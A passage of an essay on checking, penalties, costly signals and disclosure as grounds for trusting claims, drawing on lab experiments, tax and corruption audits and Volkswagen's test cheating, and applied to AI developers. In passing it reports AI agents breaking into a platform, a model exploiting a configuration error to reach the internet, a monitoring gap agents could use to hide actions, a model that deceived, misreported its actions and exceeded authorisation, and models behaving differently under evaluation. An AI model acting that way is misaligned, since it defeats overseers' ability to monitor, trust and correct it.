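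A large enough penalty for breaking a promise can change what a speaker later chooses to do. In Patell and Guest's example, a state puts assets in escrow and gets them back only if it keeps its promise. They doubt that the assets could match what the state might gain by breaking its promise in the extreme case. They also warn that a state's aims can change, because new people take charge or the same people come to want different things, so a signal that accurately conveyed its intentions last year may mislead this year. A listener who is less worried to begin with needs less reassurance, such as a hospital that is already 70 per cent confident and only needs to reach 75.

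### Shared interests

A speaker who shares the listener's interests has a reason to be honest even if no one checks. A developer that wants patients to do well would undermine its own goal by misleading the hospital, even if nobody discovered the lie. Shared interests can therefore support claims that no one can ever verify, as can a costly signal that only a truthful speaker finds worth sending.

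The speaker's and listener's interests need not match completely. In another of Little's models, the speaker puts weight b on getting the listener to act and weight 1 − b on the listener making the right choice. If acting is the wrong choice, a successful lie gains the speaker b but loses him 1 − b, so he tells the truth whenever b is at most one half. The listener therefore has to know whether the speaker cares at least as much about her making the right choice as about getting her to act.

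It is hard to find out whether a developer shares the hospital's interests. "We want what you want" is cheap talk, since a developer interested only in the sale would say it too. The hospital can look for arrangements that align the two sides' interests, such as a fee that depends on how many patients the model sorts correctly, but then someone has to count those patients. Whether the two sides' interests match also depends on the question. For example, a developer may sincerely want to prevent deaths and still prefer that the hospital not hear about a cheaper rival.

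People act on their impressions of a speaker's interests. *Hearing Voices* describes a telephone survey in which Lupia and McCubbins asked almost 1,500 people whether spending money on building more prisons was a good idea. They told some respondents what one of two talk-show hosts, Phil Donahue or Rush Limbaugh, thought. The more knowledgeable and trustworthy respondents considered the host, the more likely they were to agree with him. Some who thought a host knowledgeable but disagreed with his views moved the opposite way, so a speaker whose interests clearly oppose the listener's can be informative too. But both hosts had been giving their opinions on air for years, while a hospital meeting a developer for the first time has much less evidence of the developer's interests.

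### Signals from AI developers

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early attempt to apply signalling theory to AI. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to follow through. It sorts them by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender can recover it. A developer that publicly commits to testing a model incurs a cost only if it breaks the commitment. Test facilities cost money at the start, and continuing verification costs money for years. Investment in interpretable models also costs money at the start, but the developer may recover some of it later.

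In Spence's theory, however, a signal must also be harder for a dishonest sender to produce than for an honest one. A developer with poor safety practices can buy a test facility as easily as one with good practices, so a sceptic can infer from the building by itself only that its owner has money. CSET does warn that signals can be noisy and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

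When OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in 2023, it published a system card, a document that sets out a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The report judged that the card was overshadowed as a sign of commitment to safety by OpenAI's release of ChatGPT a few months earlier, which had made competitors hurry. It was more favourable to Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar, giving up possible revenue. A sceptic would ask how much revenue, because a developer loses least by waiting when its product isn't ready or it lacks the computers to serve many customers. A company that was simply behind could therefore have sent the same signal at a lower cost. Readers also had to consider the authors' interests, since Toner, a co-author, was then on OpenAI's board. According to Fortune, she said that the situation there reached a crisis after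 the report appeared.

OpenAI sent costlier signals in 2026. In August, *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after finding security risks in Astra, its next model. OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access.

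A company that pauses training loses time to its rivals, and one that cared nothing for security would presumably have carried on. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and another public break-in could have driven away customers or prompted regulators to step in. A company that cared only about revenue might have paused too. The pauses are also weak evidence that the repairs worked. On 22 October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Losing two weeks of training may show that OpenAI took the problem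 seriously, but someone would still have to check the fixes to establish that they work.

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report its actions accurately, and tended to exceed what users had authorised. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The admission is easier to believe than a claim of success would be, because a company seldom gains by inventing a failure in its own product.

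OpenAI's motives are less clear. An assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a safety problem, and business customers would have found out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its stock market listing until the following year. A company in that position has commercial reasons to avoid a scandal and to appear careful. Suppose a developer that puts safety first would shelve such a model nine times in ten, and a purely commercial one six times in ten. A listener who began with even odds should then be 60 per cent confident that the developer puts safety first. Shelving the model is therefore some evidence, but it leaves her confidence well short of the 75 per cent the hospital needed.

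Withholding a model can be good advertising. When Anthropic held back its model Mythos from public release, the podcaster Rob Wiblin called the decision costly, pointing out that the company's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months and that Mythos was likely to be more useful still. *Against credulous AI hype*, a forum post that quotes him, is sceptical of such commentary. The revenue figures suggest that a release would have been lucrative, but they don't show how much Anthropic gave up. A model described as too dangerous to sell also sounds impressively capable, and the company could still sell it later.

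In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge had required no sacrifice while no pause was due. Its credibility depended on what Anthropic would lose by abandoning it, which was mainly its reputation. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* relays a remark to Axios by Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, that all the AI companies give in to the incentives and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked most about safety. Anthropic evidently judged that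 it could bear such criticism.

A sceptic can reasonably conclude that if a company can rewrite a pledge on its own, the pledge gives little assurance about what the company will do under pressure. Anthropic may still have been sincere when it made the pledge, and it may still care about safety. A careful developer might believe that pausing alone would only let less careful ones take the lead, and a developer that meant to break its word could have left the pledge in place and said nothing. It is also harder for outsiders to hold the company to the new rule, because they would need to know how far ahead of its competitors it was. The pledge would have been more credible if Anthropic had put down a deposit that it would lose by weakening the pledge, but only if it valued the deposit more than keeping up with its rivals.

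The table compares the four routes, counting reputation as a penalty and warranties and bonds as costly signals.

| Route | What it requires | What it can reveal | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | A competent, honest checker with access to the facts; for deterrence, a speaker who expects the check | Whether the claim examined is true, including honest mistakes | The checker's time, and some loss of secrecy for the speaker |
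| Penalties | A real chance of discovery, and a loss that the speaker can bear and expects to suffer | That a lie would not have paid; nothing about honest mistakes | Little while speakers stay honest, apart from detection and courts |
| Costly signals | A cost that only a truthful speaker finds worth bearing; for warranties and bonds, later discovery as well | Which kind of speaker is making the claim, if the listener knows the costs and the gain | Money from truthful speakers: a lot if they pay in advance, less if only false claims trigger payment |
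| Shared interests | A speaker who cares at least as much about the listener choosing well as about getting his way | What the speaker really believes, even where nobody can check | Almost nothing where they exist, but outsiders can seldom confirm them |

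## Experiments on speakers who may be checked

The honesty threshold implies that a speaker stops lying once the chance of being checked is high enough, and that listeners who know this start to believe him. Laboratory researchers can test both predictions because they can set the chance of a check, the gain from a lie and the penalty exactly. Field studies have mostly tested only the first, on village officials, taxpayers, politicians and firms. Speakers have usually responded to the prospect of a check, though not always as the formula predicts. Listeners have often made less use of checked statements than they could have.

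Lupia and McCubbins tested their theory with coin tosses. One student told another "heads" or "tails", and the second student earned $1 for each toss she then predicted correctly. According to Lupia, hidden die rolls determined whether the adviser knew how the coin had landed and whether he earned money when she was right or when she was wrong. In some trials the experimenters added a penalty for lying, a cost of speaking or a chance that the advice would be verified, to see whether listeners would then follow the advice and choose well. Lupia concluded from the programme as a whole that people can choose competently without knowing the details.

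The coin-toss experiments could not separate the effect of correcting false statements from the effect of deterring them. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) point out in *Nothing But the Truth?* that the verification trials also imposed a small penalty on speakers caught lying. Listeners predicting an unseen coin toss also have no knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice, unlike most people deciding whether to believe an expert.

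### One speaker with a reason to lie

In *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?*, Boudreau (2007) replaced the coin with maths problems. She recruited 369 students and gave them questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, each with two possible answers and a limit of 60 seconds. Students earned 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank. Some students worked alone. In the other groups, Boudreau picked one student at random as the speaker, showed him the correct answer and let him recommend either answer. He ticked his choice behind a partition and she read it out, so that the listeners, usually 11, could not judge him by his voice or face.

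In the trials with checking, the speaker gained 50 cents for each listener who answered wrongly and lost 50 cents for each who answered correctly. When the chance of a check was below 100 per cent, Boudreau rolled a ten-sided die to decide whether to check. If she checked a false statement, she charged the speaker $2 and read out the correct answer instead. Everyone knew the chance of a check, but the listeners did not know whether she had checked the statement they were hearing.

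These payoffs imply a threshold for v. If all 11 listeners believe whatever they hear, a successful lie earns the speaker $5.50 and the truth costs him $5.50, so G is $11. F is $2, and the check comes before the listeners act, so the speaker should be honest when v is at least 11/13, or about 0.85. Boudreau herself made no prediction for chances of a check below 100 per cent, because she thought the outcome would depend on what speakers and listeners believed about each other.

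The same payoffs determine the least a listener can expect to earn by always following the speaker's advice. If the speaker lies every time and the chance of checking is 90 per cent, the listener hears the correct answer nine times in ten and earns an average of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 = 40 cents per problem. She earns more if the speaker sometimes tells the truth. The table compares this minimum with what Boudreau's listeners earned.

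| Chance of being checked | Speaker's best choice if everyone believes him | Least a listener can expect by always following the advice | Average earned per problem | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Truth | $0.50 | $0.39 | 74 |
| 90% | Truth | $0.40 | $0.25 | 33 |
| 70% | Lie | $0.20 | $0.16 | 83 |
| 50% | Lie | $0.00 | $0.23 | 31 |
| 30% | Lie | −$0.20 | $0.08 | 85 |
| No advice | – | – | $0.13 | 66 |

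Students earned three times as much when the speaker was certain to be checked as they did on their own. They also did significantly better than with no advice when the chance of checking was 90 or 50 per cent, but not when it was 70 or 30 per cent. The threshold's predictions are therefore roughly right at the extremes but poor in between. It predicts honesty at 90 per cent, where students earned only half of the possible 50 cents, and lying at 50 per cent, where they earned almost as much.

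When the chance of checking was 90 per cent, the listeners seem to have been more at fault than the speakers. A trusting listener would have averaged at least 40 cents even if the speaker lied every time, so earnings of 25 cents mean that many listeners ignored advice they should have taken, unless the die rolls were very unlucky. Some carelessness is normal in such games. With certain checking, every statement was true and listeners still fell 11 cents short of the maximum. Boudreau and McCubbins mention that when Lupia and McCubbins paid students to predict "heads" however the coin landed, only 86 per cent of the predictions were "heads". But the shortfall at 90 per cent is larger than that, and distrust seems the most likely reason for the difference.

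The 50 per cent result is odd in the other direction. If speakers had always lied, half of the statements that listeners heard would have been true, so the statements would not have helped them choose between two answers. Listeners earned 10 cents more than students who got no advice, so some speakers were probably telling the truth when a lie would have paid.

One reason may be that G was often less than $11. A listener who can solve the problem herself will not believe a lie, and a speaker who expects to mislead only two listeners has a G of $2, which lowers his threshold to 0.5. With a mix of easy and hard problems, honesty should decline gradually as checks become rarer. That doesn't explain why listeners did better at 50 per cent than at 70. Each session had one speaker and about 11 listeners, so the 31 listeners at 50 per cent heard perhaps three speakers, and one unusually honest student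 could have produced the reversal. The significance tests compare listeners' earnings without accounting for everyone in a session having heard the same speaker, so they probably overstate the significance of the differences. The 70 per cent result deserves more weight because it comes from about eight speakers.

Boudreau also tried penalties without checks, and the results fit the speaker's incentives well. She charged the speaker for every lie but let the listeners hear it. A penalty of $15 is more than the $11 at stake, so the speaker earns more by telling the truth even if everyone would believe the lie. With this penalty, listeners earned 39 cents, as much as with certain checking. Penalties of $5 and $1 are too small to deter a speaker whom everyone believes. With these, listeners earned 10 and 17 cents, the first no better than working alone and the second only slightly better.

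The threshold calculation predicts behaviour poorly when a small penalty is combined with a small chance of checking. A $1 penalty for each lie lowers the threshold only from 0.85 to about 0.77, so speakers facing a 30 per cent chance of being checked should still have lied. Yet listeners earned 26 cents in that condition, compared with 8 for the check alone and 17 for the penalty alone. With a 70 per cent chance of checking, adding the $1 penalty raised earnings from 16 to 29 cents. A second safeguard added little when the first already worked well. Listeners earned 39 cents with a $15 penalty alone and 38 when a 30 per cent check was added. Boudreau suggests that listeners use only as many safeguards as they need. The results would also fit if two weak threats together made lying feel riskier than the sums implied, but this can't be tested with her data because she reports listeners' earnings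 and not how often speakers lied.

Partial checking helped mainly the students who were weakest at maths. Those with SAT scores of 620 or lower earned 7 cents alone, and 25, 18 and 26 cents when the chance of a check was 90, 70 and 50 per cent. At 30 per cent they earned only 2 cents, so bad advice with an occasional check did not help them. Students with scores of 740 or higher earned 25 cents alone and made no significant gain when the chance of a check was 50 per cent or more. The hospital that cannot test a model is like the weaker students, so an imperfect check may help it more than it would help a buyer with its own engineers.

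### Two speakers with opposite interests

Boudreau and McCubbins recorded what speakers said as well as what listeners earned. Their 324 students answered the same kind of problem, but now heard from two informed speakers. One speaker earned money when listeners answered correctly, and the other when listeners answered incorrectly. The listeners knew this, but not which speaker was which. The experimenters drew new speakers for each problem so that nobody could build a reputation.

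In some trials, the experimenters checked both statements and replaced any lie with the correct answer. In some of those, they also charged a speaker $1 or $2 when they caught him lying. The table shows the change in how often speakers told the truth, compared with two unchecked speakers, and the change in how often listeners answered correctly, compared with students working alone.

| Checking | Truthful statements (percentage points) | Correct answers (percentage points) | Extra earnings per problem |
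|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, no charge | +5 (not significant) | +23 | $0.01 (not significant) |
| 50%, $1 charge | +41 | +46 | $0.19 |
| 50%, $2 charge | +35 | +40 | $0.13 |
| 100%, no charge | +22 (not significant) | +54 | $0.24 |
| 100%, $1 charge | +46 | +58 | $0.30 |
| 100%, $2 charge | All statements true | +60 | $0.34 |

Without a charge, checking did not significantly increase truth-telling, even when it was certain. Listeners still did much better with certain checking, because lies were corrected before reaching them. A charge of $1 made speakers far more truthful at both levels of checking. Listeners needed this most when the chance of checking was 50 per cent, because half of any remaining lies would get through.

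The $1 charge worked better than the threshold formula predicts. With that charge, the formula requires a 92 per cent chance of checking, rather than 50 per cent, if 11 listeners believe every lie, but a speaker whose rival is telling the truth cannot expect that many believers. At 50 per cent, a $1 charge is enough to deter anyone who expects to gain no more than $1 from an uncorrected lie. A lie earns $1 by moving one listener from the right answer to the wrong one, or two from the right answer to a blank. A well-informed opponent may therefore make small penalties effective by reducing what a lie can earn. This would also explain why penalties of $15, $5 and $1, charged for every lie, worked about equally well in this experiment, although only the largest had worked well on Boudreau's single speaker. *When Does Expert Testimony Improve Jurors' Decisions?*, a companion study, reports that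 smaller penalties and lower chances of checking could be just as effective as large ones at closing the gap between skilled and unskilled listeners.

With a 50 per cent chance of a check and no charge, listeners gave more correct answers than students working alone but earned no more money. This can happen when a listener answers questions she would otherwise have left blank and gets half of them right, because her gains and losses cancel out. When the two statements conflicted, these listeners earned about 25 cents less per problem than listeners who heard conflicting statements with no checking. A conflict proved that nobody had checked, because a check would have made both statements correct. Some listeners may have trusted one of the statements more because they thought it might have been checked. If so, knowing that some claims are checked can make people too confident in unchecked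 claims.

Agreement between the speakers was a much better guide. In the trials without any checks or penalties, hearing two true statements made listeners 37 percentage points more likely to answer correctly. The speakers agreed on a lie only twice, although in theory the risk of this should have led listeners to ignore them both. Listeners also did better when the speakers could argue with each other about a maths problem, where a good reason lets the listener check the answer herself. The speaker who profited from errors lied every time, but after reading both speakers' reasons, listeners were over 40 percentage points more likely to be right than students working alone.

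Minozzi and Woon note that speakers in such games commonly reveal more than theory predicts, and that the usual explanation is concern for others or a dislike of lying. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive*, offer a further explanation. They asked people to record true and false video messages about news events. Most of those whose task was to persuade chose to tell the truth even when they were paid to lie, because they wrongly expected to be more convincing. When persuasion was not part of the task, most lied when paid to. Some of the truth-telling in experiments on checking may therefore have nothing to do with the checks, which is why the groups without checks are so important.

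### Audits of officials, taxpayers and politicians

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money, where officials had much more than $2 at stake. Village officials reported what they had spent, and some kept part of the money by claiming for materials or labour that never reached the road. The government normally audited about 4 per cent of such projects. In a randomly chosen group of villages, it told officials before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would present their findings at a public village meeting.

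To measure theft without relying on the auditors, Olken had engineers dig samples out of the finished roads to estimate the materials used, and surveyed local prices and wages to estimate what each road had cost. The gap between the reported cost and this estimate was about 28 per cent in villages with the usual chance of an audit and about eight percentage points lower where an audit was certain. Encouraging villagers to attend meetings and monitor the project themselves had little effect on average.

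Making audits certain thus reduced the missing money by less than a third. Even with every project audited, v was still well below 1, because the auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as missing receipts, which are seldom enough to convict anyone. More relatives of project officials also got jobs on the audited roads, so some officials may have sought benefits that were harder to challenge. Olken's experiment is still among the strongest evidence for deterrence, because he measured what officials did with the money rather than how many were caught.

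Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority on *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), a study of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that half of their group would be. Both the audits and the letters led people to report more of the income that only they could declare, and the letters threatening a certain audit had a stronger effect than those threatening a 50% chance of one.

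Neither had any effect on income that employers and banks had already reported to the authority, because there was almost nothing left to correct. Auditors found that people had failed to declare well under 1 per cent of such income, compared with around 40 per cent of the income that taxpayers reported for themselves. Kleven and colleagues did not assign the two kinds of income at random, and people who rely on self-reported income may differ in other ways. But the gap is so wide that routine comparison with a second source probably accounts for most of it. A Dane who understates her salary faces a v close to 1 without the expense of an auditor's visit.

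For politicians, the penalty for a false claim is usually embarrassment. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), studied 1,169 state legislators in nine American states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had a local partner. Before the 2012 election, they sent a randomly chosen third of the legislators letters warning that a bad rating could damage their reputation and chances of re-election. Another third received a letter saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and the rest received nothing. About 1 per cent of the warned legislators then got a negative rating or had their accuracy questioned in the press, compared with about 2.7 per cent of the others.

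That is a large relative drop, but in a group of nearly 400 it means about four legislators instead of ten or eleven. The measure also counts only the falsehoods that somebody noticed, and fact-checkers pay little attention to most state legislators. Andrea Mattozzi, Samuel Nocito and Francesco Sobbrio later ran a related experiment on members of the Italian parliament, reported in *Fact-Checking Politicians* (2022). They worked with a fact-checking company to randomise which politicians had their false statements publicly corrected, and found that those politicians made fewer incorrect statements in the following weeks. The Italian result makes it somewhat less likely that the American one was luck, although a public correction is a stronger treatment than a letter warning that one might come.

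### From students and taxpayers to large organisations

A student in Boudreau's game knew the exact chance of a check, decided alone, and lost the money himself if caught. In a large company, an engineer may run a test, a manager choose which results to publish, and a lawyer edit the wording, while the shareholders pay any fine. The company's response to a threatened check depends on whether the person who writes the claim has reason to care about the check, and none of the laboratory games tests this.

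Experiments on firms come closer. For *No Taxation without Information* (2015), Dina Pomeranz worked with the Chilean tax authority, which sent warning letters to over 100,000 randomly selected firms. Those firms then paid more value-added tax. The increase came mostly from sales to consumers, who rarely keep receipts, and much less from sales between firms, which leave matching records on both sides. This is the same pattern as in Denmark, but among businesses. However, most of these firms were small, and in many of them the owner may have filled in the return.

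Firms do not seem to calculate as the threshold formula assumes. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023), Marcelo Bérgolo and colleagues sent letters to more than 20,000 firms in Uruguay and told some of them the chance of an audit and the size of the penalty. Information about audits made firms pay more tax, but those shown a higher probability did not respond more than those shown a lower one. A modest audit programme may therefore deter more than the formula predicts, and v = G/(G + F) is a poor guide to how a real firm will behave near the threshold. A company that employs specialists to estimate its risks, or that has been through several audits and knows what the auditors miss, may be harder to deter.

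In 1995, Minnesota's tax authority told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian reported in *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* (2001) that people on low and middle incomes then declared more tax than a comparison group, but people on high incomes declared less. Their explanation was that wealthy people with professional advisers treat an audit as a negotiation and start by declaring a low figure. Large companies also have such advisers, and the wording of many of their claims is open to argument.

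Audits can change the behaviour of organisations as well as individuals. Brazil's federal government chose municipalities for audit by public lottery, which allowed Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan to compare those that had been audited with those that had not. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), they estimated that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent, and they attributed most of this to officials' fear of legal action. That fear may be weaker at a company, because a mayor can go to prison for stealing, while a company that overstates a safety result may face nothing worse than a correction.

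The checkers in nearly all of these studies could compare the claim with an answer. Boudreau had the answer key, the Danish authority had bank records, and Olken's engineers could measure the gravel. These checkers also had no reason to favour the speaker. That was not true in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. A laboratory that reruns a developer's published test is in much the same position as Boudreau, provided it has access to the same model. There is no answer key for the claim that a model will be safe in an emergency department, so a v of 0.9 would be hard to achieve however many audits the developer underwent.

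## What speakers do when only some claims can be checked

When only some of its claims can be checked, a developer has options besides lying and telling the truth. It can withhold a bad result, describe it too vaguely for anyone to prove it wrong, or build a model that performs better on the test than in a hospital ward.

### What silence reveals

In 1981, two economists argued that speakers should not expect to gain by keeping quiet (Sanford Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*). Suppose that three developers' models have scored 90, 60 and 30 on the same safety test. Each developer may publish its score or say nothing, but a false score would be detected because a laboratory would rerun the test. The hospital knows the three scores but not which model earned which, and it pays more for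 a model that it expects to have scored higher.

If all three stay silent, the hospital expects 60 from each. The developer with 90 gains by publishing, so it does. The hospital now knows that the remaining scores are 60 and 30 and expects 45 from each silent developer, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The hospital then knows that the last developer's score is 30, even if that developer stays silent. Economists call this process unraveling. It works for any number of developers, because the best of those who stay silent can always gain by publishing.

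If developers behaved like this, the hospital would need someone to check the scores they published, but it would not need a law forcing them to publish. Real markets seem to unravel only partly. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), Alan Mathios studied salad dressing before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings had labels, but most of the fattier ones did not. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content. The fattiest lost sales once they had to carry a label, so shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles.

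### Why silence can still pay

The hospital can treat silence as bad news only if it is sure that the developer has a score. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops this assumption. Suppose a fourth developer never ran the test, cannot prove that it didn't, and has a model that would score 60 on average. Once the developers with 90 and 60 have published, the hospital expects (60 + 30)/2 = 45 from each of the two that remain silent. The developer with 30 gains 15 points in the hospital's estimate because the hospital cannot distinguish it from the untested developer, which loses 15 points.

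The gain shrinks as untested developers become rarer. If only one developer in ten had no score, and the rest were evenly divided among scores of 90, 60 and 30, silence would be worth 37.5. A public register where developers had to record tests before running them would help the hospital tell an untested model from one with a bad score. Leading medical journals similarly require researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients.

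Publishing can also harm the developer or the public. A developer may have to reveal its test questions, which spoils them for future use, or tell criminals what its model can do. Suppose the developer considers this harm as bad as losing 20 points. The developer with 90 still publishes. The developer with 60 would be left with 40, so its choice depends on how the hospital interprets silence. If the hospital takes silence to mean 30, the developer publishes. If the hospital expects it to stay silent, it does, because the hospital then treats silence as 45, the average of 30 and 60. A developer that is silent only because it dislikes its score can therefore benefit when another has a genuine reason for secrecy.

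Listeners may not infer bad news from silence, even when silence has no innocent explanation. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number and could either report it truthfully or say nothing, and he earned more if the other player guessed high. Players reported high numbers and tended to withhold low ones. Without repeated feedback, many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence, so players earned more by withholding low numbers than by reporting them. A hospital that buys this kind of model once in several years gets very little feedback.

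Film studios profit when audiences make the same mistake. Studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, usually because it is bad. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo estimated in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012) that such films earned between 10 and 30 per cent more than comparable films that critics had seen. Cinema audiences at least know that reviews exist, but a hospital reading a long safety report may not know which tests the developer could have included, so it may not notice or become suspicious when one is missing.

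### Precise lies and vague ones

A developer that has to say something can be vague. Vague wording lowers v, however many claims the checker examines, because a vague claim is harder to prove false. A developer with a failed model might make the precise claim that the model misses at most one urgent patient in 100, or the vague claim that it "performs reliably". Suppose the precise claim is worth 10 to the developer if the hospital believes it and the vague one only 6, the developer loses 10 if exposed in either case, and checks happen before the purchase.

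If v is 0.1 for the precise claim and 0.05 for the vague one, the precise lie brings in 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on average and the vague one 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 10 = 5.2, so the developer tells the precise lie. If better checking raises v to 0.5 for the precise claim but leaves it unchanged for the vague one, the precise lie brings in nothing on average, while the vague one still brings in 5.2. The developer then switches to the vague lie instead of admitting the failure.

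A wary hospital would ask why the developer had given no figure, and would pay less for the vague claim. But a developer that has tested its model very little has nothing precise to say, so the hospital can't be sure that the vague claim hides a failure. Complicated wording can also mislead a wary reader. In another experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, *Complex Disclosure* (2022), senders had to report the truth but could make the report as complicated as they liked. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and profited because readers made systematic mistakes in interpreting them.

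Promises can also be too vague to check. Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which state what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), these documents had become fuller but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. If a company promises to act when risk becomes "unacceptable" but gives no number, an auditor cannot show that it broke the promise.

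Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, go further and argue that easier checking can make a sender less precise overall. In their model, a sender such as a government addresses a large public about something that is either true or false. Each listener wants to act in line with the truth and can look it up, though this is harder for some people than for others. The sender wants the public to act as if matters were somewhat better than they are. Before it learns the truth, it commits to a rule for what it will announce. Any checkable claim it makes must be true, but it can withhold evidence and add a label that nobody can check, such as "promising". Lukyanov and Safaryan find that the sender's best rule conveys less as checking becomes easier, which they explain by saying that bold claims invite scrutiny.

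The conclusion depends on several of these assumptions. Lukyanov and Safaryan find that easier checking could make the sender's announcements either more or less informative if the sender can only show evidence or stay silent, and cannot use an uncheckable label. The conclusion also depends on the size of the audience. In Yang's model, an online platform deals with a single customer and gives him more information to discourage him from checking. When he can look up the quality of products, the platform raises its standard for recommending them. It also tells him which products are good but not outstanding, between 0.50 and 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that he will buy them without looking them up.

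Lukyanov and Safaryan's mathematics also has a problem. Let μ be the public's belief that the good news is true, λ the share of people who check, and b the sender's bias. The sender's average loss in their formula is b² + (1 − λ)²μ(1 − μ). This is smallest when μ is 0 or 1, meaning the public knows the truth. A sender free to choose any rule would therefore reveal everything, however easy or hard checking was. Bold claims do not lead to more checking in the model either, because the benefit of checking is μ(1 − μ), which is 0.25 for a listener with even odds and only 0.09 for one who is 90 per cent sure. Their prediction may still be right, but the example of the precise and vague lies is a better reason to expect it, because there the checker can catch only the precise one.

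### Credit for claims that nobody checked

A check on one claim may change what listeners think of others. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) with true and false news headlines. When they put warnings on some of the false headlines, people rated those as less accurate, but rated the headlines without warnings as slightly more accurate than people who saw no warnings at all did. In a second experiment, people who saw no labels said they would consider sharing about 30 per cent of the false stories. When some false stories carried a warning, people would consider sharing 16 per cent of those, but 36 per cent of the false stories without one.

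Fact-checkers examine only a small share of the news, so a reader cannot tell whether a story without a warning passed a check or was never checked. Trusting a story more because it has no warning would be sensible if fact-checkers examined every story instead. When Pennycook and colleagues also labelled some of the true stories as true, this extra trust disappeared, presumably because readers could now see that a story with no label was unchecked.

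An audit of one claim can give a developer's other claims the same kind of unearned credit, depending on who chose the claim to audit. Suppose half of all developers are careful and make only true claims. The others are careless, and each of their claims has an even chance of being true. Every developer makes ten claims, so before any audit a given claim is 75 per cent likely to be true. If an auditor picks one at random and confirms it, the developer is twice as likely to be careful as careless, which justifies raising the probability that each of its other nine claims is true to about 83 per cent.

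Now suppose the developer picks the claim to be audited and knows which of its claims are true. A careless developer will almost always have a true claim to offer, so passing the audit shows almost nothing about which kind of developer it is. Each of the other nine claims is now only about 72 per cent likely to be true, because a careless developer has used one of its true claims for the audit. A hospital would be mistaken to trust the whole document more because the word "audited" is on the cover. An auditor can help by choosing the claims itself, as far as its access inside the company allows, and by listing what it did not examine, provided the developer cannot redact the list.

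### Performing for the test

A speaker can also arrange for a claim to be true only while someone is checking it. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold nearly half a million diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. According to a notice the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent the company in September 2015, the software did this using the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emissions controls in full during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

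The regulators' measurements were accurate and Volkswagen's cars did pass the test, so more frequent tests of the same kind would not have exposed the cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered in 2014 that emissions were higher on ordinary roads by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before admitting that it had cheated, and in 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties. The prospect of such large penalties had not deterred the people responsible, probably because they did not expect anyone to measure the cars outside a laboratory. The European Union began to require road tests for new models in 2017.

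AI models can sometimes recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it.

### What AI developers leave out

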